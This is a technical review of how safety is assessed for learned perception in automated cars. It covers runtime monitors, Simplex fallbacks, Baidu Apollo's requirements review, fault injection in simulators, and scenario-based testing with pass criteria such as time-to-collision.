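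| Group | Practice | What it does | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Data coverage | Represents every condition in the ODD in the training and test data | A list of ODD conditions with the number of images for each |
| Safety margin | Robustness training | Trains the network on degraded or altered images | Training code that alters the images, and accuracy results on degraded ones |
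| Fail-safe | Calibrated uncertainty | Makes the stated confidence match the observed accuracy | Calibration results, and later software that uses the confidence |
| Fail-safe | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Flags images unlike the training data | A detector in the running code, with measured error rates |
| Fail-safe | Abstention | Lets the network decline to answer | A "reject" output and a defined reaction to it |
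| Fail-safe | Runtime monitor | Checks perception during driving and triggers a correction | A separate module that can intervene |
| Fail-safe | Verified fallback | Takes over with a simpler function that engineers can verify | The switching logic, the proof and the conditions under which it holds |

An assessment of data coverage starts from the ODD. An ODD with three road types, four kinds of weather and three light levels has 36 combinations of conditions. A collection of 100,000 images could easily include none from one of them, such as a rural road in fog at night. Even data that covers every combination can have gaps. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and must then detect people in winter clothes. The reviewer should check that the team derived its list of conditions from the ODD rather than from the images it already had.

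In robustness training, engineers add noise, blur or artificial rain to the training images to make the network less sensitive to them. This helps with what Ferreira and colleagues call covariate shift, in which the scene is ordinary but weather, lighting or a sensor defect has changed the image. It is unlikely to help with an overturned truck, which may be clear in the image but looks unlike the trucks in the training data. Some teams also train on adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. The reviewer can usually find these alterations in the training code and should compare them with the ODD. Random pixel noise, for instance, is a poor substitute for water droplets on a lens.

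A network is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is correct. If it reports 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of them should be correct. If only 700 are, the network is overconfident, and engineers can rescale its scores using images that they kept out of training. They can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Both methods have limits. Scores that are well calibrated on dry days may be overconfident in fog, and a pedestrian whom the network misses entirely may leave no detection to score. The reviewer should also check that the planning software uses the score, because otherwise the score cannot make the system safer.

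Out-of-distribution detectors compare a new image with the training data to flag unfamiliar inputs. In one study, a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, could not correctly label a dog crossing the road because the dataset has no category for dogs. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that unfamiliarity is the right thing to measure, since some unfamiliar images are harmless and the network gets some familiar ones wrong. They would judge a detector by how many wrong predictions it catches. By that standard, showing that a detector can distinguish one image collection from another is weak evidence of safety.

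When a network abstains, the system still needs to react because the car is moving. If the object belongs to none of the network's categories, Ferreira and colleagues advise against a reaction that relies on getting a better answer later. Their advice would allow slowing down but not querying the same network again.

A runtime monitor needs a requirement it can check with the signals it has. For a mobile robot in a factory, engineers can translate "must not collide with a human" into a comparison between the braking distance and the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues explain that this is harder for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal isn't enough to distinguish the two. A camera image contains the information, but extracting it takes another learned component. The monitor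 is then either too cautious or nearly as hard to verify as the network it monitors.

False alarms also matter, because a monitor that checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks would interrupt the drive about every three hours. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a hierarchy of monitors to address this and reports that the hierarchy reliably catches missed objects with a very low false-alarm rate.

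### Simplex and its successors

The Simplex architecture is the best-known way to build a verified fallback. When the system approaches an unsafe state, a monitor switches control from a complex controller that nobody can verify to a simple, verified one. Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex for control systems in the 1990s, and the runtime assurance that aircraft designers use builds on the same idea.

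Sha and colleagues later adapted this to perception in a design called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer groups the points measured by a lidar, a laser scanner, into objects using geometry alone. This method is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The method then detects every obstacle half a metre high at up to 40 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 40 metres from about 69 km/h. At higher speeds the guarantee no longer holds for an obstacle of that height. A reviewer who finds such a fallback in a design therefore also needs to find the speed limit that makes it valid, and the code that enforces the limit.

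Perception Simplex can detect an obstacle but cannot identify it or determine which lane it is in. Its only response is to brake to a stop, so it stops for many harmless objects. Bansal, Sha and colleagues try to reduce these stops by letting the learned software and the safety layer exchange information.

The safety layer sends the obstacle's position to the planning software and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The safety layer also uses the learned lane detector to determine where an obstacle is. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

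Safety standards normally rule out the second link, because an unverified component could then pass errors to the verified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that the link is acceptable if the borrowed function is independent of the function the safety layer protects. They consider two functions independent if neither passes information to the other, even indirectly. They forbid borrowing from anything upstream of the obstacle detector, because one upstream error could then make both the detector and its safeguard fail.

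They prove that if only the learned obstacle detector fails, the new design is as safe as the old one. The difference appears when the lane detector fails at the same time. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car behave unsafely, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe behaviour is then:

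- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex;
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with the new design;
- *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) with no safety layer.

If *f*₁ is 0.1, *f*₂ is 0.5 and *f*₃ is 0.2, these are 0.10, 0.19 and 0.55. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because neither design is guaranteed to be safe when lane detection fails, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

This is a fair trade only if the two detectors rarely fail together. Under the definition of independence, both can read the same camera image, and in the test car both were outputs of a single neural network, TransFuser++. Low sun could plausibly make both fail at once. The proof does not estimate how often that would happen, so a reviewer would have to treat it as a possible common-cause failure and ask for evidence.

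Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, by making the learned software drive as if an obstacle were not there. They ran each design ten times per scenario. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car hit it every time, and both Simplex designs, Perception Simplex and the new one, stopped every time. When the obstacle was beside the lane, no car hit it. The unprotected car finished all ten runs, Perception Simplex finished one and the new design finished seven. In a test of the replanning link in another simulator, nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

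These results show that the mechanism works and removes many needless stops. The CARLA tests took place in clear daylight, and the evaluation assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it relevant to divided highways, but crossing traffic remains an open problem.

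### Apollo on the A270

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (March 2022) reports the detailed results of a review that applied both kinds of criteria, tactics and AI-safety practices, to Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's large open-source driving system. Kochanthara, who also led the Twizy study, and a new group of colleagues assessed the perception system of Apollo 7.0 for use on a 3.4 km stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway.

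The reviewers considered only one short stretch of road, which kept the ODD small enough to describe in detail. They used this description to carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which produced safety goals and their risk levels. With fault trees, they broke the whole-vehicle goals into goals for individual components, and they derived separate lists of requirements for traditional software and machine-learned components.

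As in the Twizy review, they then searched for design choices that could meet each requirement, using the material available on Apollo's perception system. They recorded where they had looked, the design decisions they had found, the verdict and the reason for it. This record matters more here than for the Twizy because deciding whether a training method is adequate takes more judgement than recognising a heartbeat.

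Apollo's design met 38 of the 58 requirements. It met all those on traditional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the requirements, counts 30 based on safety tactics and 28 on machine-learning design. If that matches the reviewers' division, Apollo met all 30 in the first group and 8 of the 28 in the second. The overall score of 66% would then combine 100% on the first group with 29% on the second, and it would change if the reviewers had split either group into more requirements.

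The perfect score contrasts sharply with that of the Twizy, which met only 6 of its 31 requirements. Apollo's developers had evidently included conventional safeguards in the design. The low score also fits an earlier study of Apollo's source code, *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, which found that the software relied heavily on learned models and generally lacked adequate tests.

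One of the 58 requirements is that if moderate rain degrades the software that detects and tracks obstacles with the camera, this must not lead to a wrong estimate of the state of vehicles or other obstacles. To check this, a reviewer could look for rainy images in the training data, an uncertainty estimate that rises in rain, or a way for the radar and lidar to compensate for the camera. Because the requirement does not define how large an error makes an estimate wrong, a reviewer can establish that Apollo has other sensors to fall back on, but not whether they are accurate enough.

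Balu and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the 58 requirements. They gave GPT-3.5 a component and its known weakness, then compared its answers with the reviewers' wording. The average similarity score was about the same whether or not the model could look up safety standards and Apollo's documentation. In the rain example, though, the version with the most information added that the car should use other sensors, such as the radar or lidar in Apollo's design. An engineer would find that addition useful, but it did not raise the similarity score.

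Baidu has released new versions since 7.0, and a change to a network or its training data can alter the answer to any of the 28 machine-learning requirements. Anyone citing the result for a current version would need to repeat the review.

### Practices that leave no public trace

Baidu could object that an outside reviewer sees only what the company has published. Its engineers may have checked their data against hundreds of road conditions without releasing the results. A verdict of "unmet" would then mean only that the reviewers found no evidence.

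The objection could also explain part of the gap between the two groups of requirements. A heartbeat or a sanity check has to be in the code that runs in the car, and Apollo's code is public. Developers address data coverage and robustness training before the network goes into the car. A public repository often includes the finished network without the images or scripts that produced it, so these practices are much easier to overlook than a heartbeat.

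Safeguards that work during driving, such as an uncertainty estimate, a detector for unfamiliar inputs or a fallback, have to be somewhere in the running software. If reviewers search that software thoroughly and find no such safeguard, it is probably missing. Evidence of a training practice, however, may be in developer records that the reviewer has not seen. A review would be more informative if it reported driving safeguards and training practices separately, and used a third verdict, "no evidence found", where such records may exist. The reviewer could then ask the developer for them.

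A company that wants others to rely on its system should still have to produce those records. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows that this is possible, at least on a small scale. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a simulator. Its developers published the software with a complete safety case for its learned component, so an outsider can check their claims without guessing what happened during training. They kept the ODD minimal, which made the task far easier than it would be for Apollo.

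### What a review should cover now

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends the review to activities that leave little trace in the code. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) summarise its life cycle in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A team starts with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements, then manages the data, develops the model, and verifies and validates it. After release, the team monitors the system and must reapprove any modified version before putting it back into operation.

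ISO/PAS 8800 is most useful to a reviewer for its treatment of data. It links each AI safety requirement to requirements on the dataset. A reviewer could trace the rain requirement to a stated need for rainy images and then to the images themselves, or start with a group of images and check which safety requirement it serves. The approach is not limited to cars, since Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has applied the same life cycle to detecting people near industrial machines.

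Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm also argue that reviewers often start with an incomplete list of components. Teams tend to leave out of further safety analysis any component without an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), known as a QM component, but a machine-learned QM component can cause an accident without malfunctioning.

Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the component mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, and the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path and leaves its lane. They rate severity at S2, exposure at E2 and controllability at C2. These ratings add up to six, one below the total needed for the lowest ASIL, so the ISO 26262 analysis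 ends there.

ISO 21448, the standard on performance insufficiencies, instead requires a closer look at the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, even if exposure is low. The hands-off feature meets this condition. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the risk is too high to accept, so the example shows how the first analysis can miss a hazard but not how often this happens. Their conclusion for reviewers still seems right. A review that takes its requirements only from goals with an ASIL would never examine this component.

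They then derive numerical requirements for it as a proof of concept. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is therefore far stricter, and a reviewer who accepted the 99% figure as sufficient would approve a much worse component.

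Even the stricter limit of one false classification in ten hours does not establish that the risk is acceptable. At 100 km/h, that is one false classification per thousand kilometres, while Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, no more than one in a thousand of these errors could end in an undesired event. Whether the driver and the remaining safeguards stop the other 999 from doing so depends on how the whole car responds to a wrong classification, which a reviewer cannot determine from the component's design.

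## Injecting faults in simulation to test the safeguards

In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces a fault or error, such as a wrong classification, into a running system and records how the whole car responds. This would endanger people on a public road, so testers do most of it in simulation, where they can repeat the same drive hundreds of times.

### Turning a requirement into a test

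One requirement given earlier is that a car detect a frozen lane camera within half a second. This specifies the fault, but the tester still has to choose where in the system to freeze the image, when, for how long and on what road.

Where the tester injects a fault determines which safeguards the test exercises. If the tester freezes the picture inside the simulated camera, the camera may keep sending messages on schedule, and a heartbeat check will then pass. If the tester blocks the messages between the camera and the lane software, the heartbeat stops and the check should respond. The car loses fresh images in both cases, so a thorough test plan includes both.

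The driving situation determines how hard the test is. On a straight, empty road, a car can usually drive for a second using an old image without harm. At 100 km/h it travels 14 metres in half a second, and that distance matters much more at the start of a bend.

The tester then measures how long the system takes to detect the fault, how and how quickly it reacts, and how the drive ends, for example the smallest gap to another vehicle. A car that takes 0.9 seconds to detect the frozen image on a straight road fails the FSR even though nothing bad happens, while one that detects it in 0.4 seconds meets the FSR but may still leave its lane in a tight bend. In the second case the FSR is probably too lax, which a reviewer who takes it as given would not discover.

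To imitate hardware faults, testers often flip a bit (change a 0 to 1, or the reverse) in the result of a processor instruction. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two early tools, AVFI and Kayotee, that imitate faults in the sensors, processors or memory of a simulated car. With Kayotee, a tester can also trace an error through the software to see whether it reaches the controls.

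Messages can also arrive late or not at all. *FaultGene* (2026), a hardware-in-the-loop method, delays the timestamps on sensor data and treats a message as lost when the delay exceeds what the perception software tolerates. It also shifts a sensor's assumed position and angle to simulate the sensor being knocked out of place.

To simulate perception errors, the tester edits the list of objects that the perception software passes to the planning software. The tester can delete a pedestrian, add a car that does not exist or move a lorry two metres to the left. Such errors can occur even when no part is broken, so these edits can also imitate a performance insufficiency.

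### Why testers also drive without the fault

A crash after an injected fault may have another cause. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested OpenPilot, which steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. They first ran six highway scenarios 20 times each without injecting errors. The car crashed in 12 of the 120 runs, ten of them in a scenario where the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes to a stop. Without these runs, they would have blamed injected errors for crashes that can happen without any.

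One fault-free run is rarely enough as a baseline, because repeated simulations of the same drive can differ. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran each scenario 50 times without faults. In one city scenario, Apollo's smallest gap to the obstacle ahead had a median of about 11 metres across runs, but was 8.7 metres in the closest run. A nine-metre gap after an injection would therefore not be evidence that the fault had an effect.

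### Testing a safety concept before there is a car

Testers can inject faults long before a vehicle exists. *AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) describes a simulation platform for the stage when engineers have FSRs and a rough architecture but no product. A manufacturer might then be deciding whether an automated car can reuse the front camera from an existing emergency-braking system. Reusing it saves money, but the FSRs have to allow for the older camera's field of view. The architect depends on estimates from several groups of specialists, which can conflict.

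AD-EYE is a co-simulation, in which separate simulation programs run in step and exchange data. One program models the road, traffic, weather and sensors. The driving software, an open-source system called Autoware, receives the simulated sensor data and sends back steering and braking commands. Testers can add dead pixels or noise to a camera image, or alter values inside the driving software. They script faults and scenarios in the same place, so they can automate tests of many combinations of the two.

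In the case study, Autoware drives the car while a separate safety channel monitors for danger and can disconnect Autoware and bring the car to a safe stop. The simulator gives the safety channel the true position of everything on the road. This makes the channel a good check on Autoware, but the set-up cannot test whether a real safety channel, using its own sensors, would detect the same dangers.

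Mohan and Törngren used the platform to refine some requirements and to check assumptions about sensors' fields of view, but they call the results preliminary and give no figures. They acknowledge that the software connecting the parts does not reproduce the real-time behaviour of a car's computers. Meeting a half-second deadline in AD-EYE is therefore weak evidence that the finished car will meet it. The platform seems better suited to questions such as whether the camera can see far enough to the side, which are much cheaper to answer before building the car.

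### Searching for the faults that matter

Once the driving software exists, the number of possible faults becomes a problem because most of them have no effect. Jha and colleagues injected about 5,000 random faults into Apollo 3.0 and NVIDIA's DriveAV driving system. They counted a hazard whenever the car came within a metre of the obstacle ahead or left its lane. They found no hazards in several weeks of simulation.

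In 2,400 of these runs, Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. About 2% of the flips changed a driving command without warning, and the car recovered every time. Another 7% made the software crash or freeze. They expect a backup system to handle these crashes and freezes, but they did not test one, so the result provides little evidence about the safeguards that many FSRs require.

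Injected faults can fail to cause a collision for several reasons. The software in these tests received new sensor data 7.5 times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. Filters smooth out sudden jumps, and much of the time there is nothing nearby to hit. DriveAV also performed better than Apollo when the testers deleted an obstacle, partly because it has a second neural network that detects free road surface. This result from a running system is some evidence that diverse redundancy can work.

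Persistent faults were more dangerous. When the testers forced DriveAV's throttle to the wrong value for 30 frames in a row, the car compensated by braking afterwards. In one Apollo run, however, 30 throttle faults came too late in the drive for the car to stop in time.

To find dangerous single faults, Jha and colleagues calculate a safety margin,

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while *δ* is above zero. On a motorway, another car cutting in might reduce the margin from 20 metres to 2, and a brief burst of throttle at that moment could cause a crash. The same burst a few seconds earlier would be harmless. The search for such moments works as follows.

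1. Run the scenario without faults and record the software's variables in every frame.
2. Train a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable depends on others, on fault-free runs and runs with random faults.
3. For each frame and each type of fault, set the affected variable to its faulty value and use the network to predict the car's motion one step later.
4. Calculate the new stopping distance, and keep the fault if it turns a positive margin into zero or less.
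5. Simulate only the faults that remain.

They applied this search to Apollo. Each scenario had 98,400 possible single faults (41 types in each of 2,400 frames). At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would have taken 615 days per scenario. The search covered three scenarios in under four hours and selected 561 faults, which took another 54 hours to simulate. Of these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard. These 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those in which the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake.

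The comparison with random injection is a little unfair. About one in 640 of the possible faults was hazardous (460 of 295,200), so 5,000 random picks from the same list should have found about eight hazards. The random runs probably found none because about half of them flipped processor bits, which seldom affects the controls.

It is also unclear how many dangerous faults the search missed, because the 82% measures only how often the faults it chose were dangerous. If one in a thousand of the rejected faults were dangerous, the search would have missed almost 300 hazards. It can choose only from the 41 fault types that someone listed, each lasting a single frame.

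### Imitating a detector's mistakes

The difficulty with perception errors is making them realistic. One could simulate the sensors in enough detail for the real perception software to make its usual mistakes, but this takes a lot of computing, and simulated images still differ from real ones. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes replacing the sensors and perception software with a perception error model, which takes the true list of objects from the simulator, distorts it and passes it to the planning software.

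The quality of the distortions depends on the data behind them. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted their model to nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. They ran the recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared the objects it reported with the annotated ones. They divided the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep. For each cell and each of four visibility levels, the model stores the probability that a detected object disappears at the next step, the probability that a missed one reappears, and the typical error in position. Where a cell has little data, the model draws on neighbouring cells.

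The model needs both probabilities because an average detection rate does not show how long a miss lasts. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian 10% of the time, and both update twice a second. In the first, each miss is independent of the last, so a miss lasts just over half a second on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time. In the second, a missed pedestrian has a 90% chance of being missed again at the next update, so the average miss lasts five seconds and the car travels about 70 metres.

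Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model to the front camera, one to the lidar, and one to the camera, lidar and radar together. They ran Apollo 500 times with each model in each of three scenarios, plus 250 error-free runs per scenario. With the camera model, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99% of runs. It came that close in 62% of runs behind a slow vehicle and in 59% of runs that combined the two scenarios, but it never came that close in any scenario with the other two models.

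The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it gave the wrong position, so Apollo did not predict the collision. A tester who compared only detection rates would have missed this. Even a result of no near-collisions in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would be far too high for real pedestrians.

An error model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with its real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues note that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective. A model fitted to data also cannot reproduce errors from conditions missing from the recordings. Because this model starts from objects that exist, it never produces false detections of nonexistent objects.

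### Which perception errors do the most harm

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) includes such phantom objects. It uses "hallucination" for any distortion in the perception software's output, whatever the cause. This definition partly answers the objection that testers inject only the faults they have thought of. A dirty lens, an overloaded processor and an unknown software bug can all make the same car disappear from the list of detected objects, so one test covers all three. Testers still have to think of the distortion and how long it lasts.

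In the simulation, a car crosses an intersection without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the side at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller looks for a gap in this traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The framework ran 8,695 times with fault injection off and 9,661 times with it on. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the runs with injection off.

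| Error | What the testers changed | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removed one crossing vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | Removed all vehicles in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | Rotated vehicles' positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | Added a vehicle that did not exist | 2.2 times |
| Latency | Delayed the information by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 times |
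| Linear drift | Changed vehicles' distance from the intersection | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Only about 1% of the runs without injected faults ended in a collision, so even with missed detections the rate was only about 6%. The averages also combine settings with very different effects. A 25-degree rotation to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, but no rotation to the left had a clear effect. The longer delay tripled the odds, while the shorter one made no significant difference. Nascimento and colleagues attribute some of these patterns to the layout of the single intersection they tested, and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere.

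The figures also understate the effect of an error when it is present. Each setting gave the error a probability between 1% and 50%. For permanent errors, the software made one random draw at the start of the run, so on average about 82% of those runs contained no error. Every type of error had the same mix of probabilities, so the ranking is still fair.

The results for distance are harder to accept. The smallest gap to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres with injection off and 1.73 metres less in the runs with permanent errors. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, even a gap of zero in every run with an error would lower the average by only 1.57 metres. Unless the description of the set-up is wrong, something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two groups of runs. The collision figures look sounder, because the odds of a collision at probabilities of 1%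 and 5% did not differ significantly from the odds with injection off.

### How much safety mechanisms help

The controller at the intersection had no safeguards against these errors. Chen and colleagues added safeguards to OpenPilot and counted how many accidents the safeguards prevented. They injected errors into OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, into its estimate of how sharply to steer, or into both. They ran each combination of error and safeguards about 120 times. With no safeguards, every run ended in an accident.

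| Safeguards switched on | Wrong distance | Wrong steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, plus limits on commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |
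| Learned controller that takes over | 33% | 40% | 23% |

In the first column, emergency braking prevented every accident when it had an independent sensor, but only about a fifth when it relied on a shared input. A reviewer who checked only whether the design included emergency braking would rate both versions the same. The 100% is an upper bound, because the simulated independent sensor always supplied correct data.

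Adding safeguards did not always help. When both estimates were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with the other safeguards prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency braking, which overrides the driver's steering. But the limits on commands seem to be at least partly responsible, because the prevention rate fell to 38% when only they were added and rose again with emergency braking. Either way, a reviewer who judged each FSR separately would probably miss this conflict between safeguards.

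The simulated driver follows fixed rules, so its results are approximate. It prevented 78% of accidents from wrong steering with a reaction time of one second, and 40% with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds. Level 4 has no driver to intervene, and neither the emergency braking nor the learned controller alone prevented more than 41% of those accidents. The learned controller avoided nearly all forward collisions when the distance was wrong, but it left the lane in about two thirds of those runs, even though it received correct data.

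In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a safeguard for driverless cars, a monitor called Argus. They added it to three end-to-end driving systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path. The hazards came from the traffic, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and not from injected faults. The results therefore concern performance insufficiencies, and Wang and colleagues state that sensor faults and control delays are outside the design.

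Argus uses its own perception network to predict where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds. If Argus predicts a collision or a missed stop signal in most of its last five checks, a rule-based controller takes over, steering around obstacles and setting the speed according to what is ahead. The original system regains control after 20 clear checks in a row. Argus also takes over when the car is stuck.

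Across 240 simulated routes, Argus prevented 64% of violations, which included collisions, missed stop signals and stalls. The three systems completed 33–40% of the 220 shorter routes without a violation, up from 14–17%, but still completed none of the 20 long routes without one. The 150% improvement in driving score that Wang and colleagues report is the average of a 54% gain on the shorter routes and a 247% gain on the long ones, where the original scores were below 1 out of 100.

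Even with Argus, the cars had between four and five collisions per kilometre on the shorter routes, which are dense with hazards. When the simulator gave Argus perfect information about its surroundings, the number fell only to about four, so better perception alone would not prevent most of the remaining collisions. The more likely causes are errors in predicting how other road users will move and in choosing a manoeuvre. About a third of the takeovers were unnecessary, which on a real road could mean braking or swerving for no reason.

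### How many injections are enough

These percentages are not accident rates, because the testers chose how often to inject faults. To estimate an accident rate, an analyst has to combine the test results with the frequency of real faults. Fault injection can check some of the assumptions in that calculation, such as Kölbl and Leue's assumption that the hardware detects 99% of its faults. If the system detects all 299 of 299 injected faults, a tester can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of faults.

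Stricter claims require many more injections. Kölbl and Leue assumed 99.99% detection for their improved design, and verifying that rate would take about 30,000 injections without a miss. At nine minutes each, as in the Apollo runs, that is about 187 days of simulation. The tester would also have to pick faults at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real hardware. A guided search picks the most dangerous faults, so its results cannot be used to estimate the detection rate.

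## Testing whole-system behaviour in simulated scenarios

A car can also drive badly when every part works as its makers intended. To find such problems, testers run the complete driving system in simulated traffic and judge how it drives. They describe each test as a scenario, which sets out the road, the other road users, conditions such as rain, and the course of events.

### From a description to a test case

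A functional scenario describes the events in words. For example, an automated car is driving on a motorway when a slower car in the next lane moves in front of it, which engineers call a cut-in. This description is enough to link the scenario to a hazard, but a simulator cannot run it. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it. The values below are illustrative.

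| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–120 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–100 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 10–60 m | 25 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–2 m/s | 1 m/s |

Ten values for each of four parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios. Adding three levels each of rain, daylight and road curvature raises the number to 270,000, which would take more than six months to run at one minute per scenario.

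A concrete scenario can also depart from its chosen values, because the car under test controls its own speed. In *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Apollo drove in a simulation of a recorded cut-in. The gap was 7 metres in the recording but about 36 metres in the simulation, because Apollo had slowed down for the other car. This made the simulated case much easier. Testers can prevent this by having the other car move over only when the gap and the speed difference reach the chosen values.

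### Deciding what counts as a pass

The simplest criterion is that the car hits nothing, but this treats a near miss as a success. Testers therefore also record the minimum distance to other road users. What counts as a safe distance depends on speed, so they often add the time-to-collision (TTC), which is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed:

TTC = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front).

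In the concrete cut-in above, the gap is 25 metres and closes at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), so the TTC starts at 4.5 seconds. The tester keeps the lowest value from the run. TTC is defined only while the gap is closing. A car travelling five metres behind another, both at 100 km/h, has no TTC, although it would probably crash if the car in front braked hard. Where paths cross, testers can use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the shared area and another entering it.

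Traffic rules supply further criteria, such as not entering a junction on a red light. A car can break these without coming near anyone.

A criterion is useful as safety evidence only if it connects to a safety goal. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shekar and Arab (2025) start from the hazard analysis, which describes each dangerous situation in words. A language model turns the description into simulator code, and another program evaluates the criteria from the recorded runs. For a goal such as "do not hit a person crossing the road", the scenario might be a child running out between parked cars. The criteria would be no collision and a time to collision (TTC) that never falls below 1.2 seconds, the threshold Shekar and Arab use.

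They do not explain which goal each scenario serves or why 1.2 seconds is the right limit. At 30 km/h, a car 1.2 seconds from the child is 10 metres away and needs about 6 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, it is 16.7 metres away and needs 16.1 metres to stop, which leaves almost no time to react. A threshold derived from the safety goal would have to rise with speed.

Shekar and Arab ran CARLA's built-in autopilot 1,024 times and recorded 127 collisions. The collision rate was 17% in scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists and 7% in those with other vehicles. However, one scenario is recorded as a collision with a minimum distance of 30 metres and a lowest time to collision (TTC) of 4.26 seconds. Both values should be zero in a collision, so there is reason for caution about the detailed results.

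Shekar and Arab also report 100% coverage of their parameters. Their index divides each parameter's range into five to nine values and checks that each value occurs in at least one run, so nine well-chosen runs could score 100%. The parameters have 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 7% of them. By a separate measure, the runs covered 87% of the combinations that Shekar and Arab consider critical. This measure is more informative if they identified the right combinations.

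### Choosing the cases

Since nobody can run every combination, the way testers choose cases largely determines what they can conclude from the results.

| Method | How testers choose cases | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalogue | Take them from a standard or shared list | Comparing systems | Developers can tune a system to the list |
| Derivation from vehicle dynamics | Calculate which cases a car can only just handle | Testing the limits of the system | Assumes that easier cases are safe too |
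| Search for failures | Use earlier results to pick the next case | Finding failures cheaply | Gives no failure rate |
| Random sampling | Draw them as often as they occur in traffic | Estimating a failure rate | Most cases are easy |

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) publishes a standard that catalogues scenarios by combining road layouts with the movements of surrounding vehicles. An automated system has to avoid collisions at least as well as the standard's model of a competent and careful human driver.

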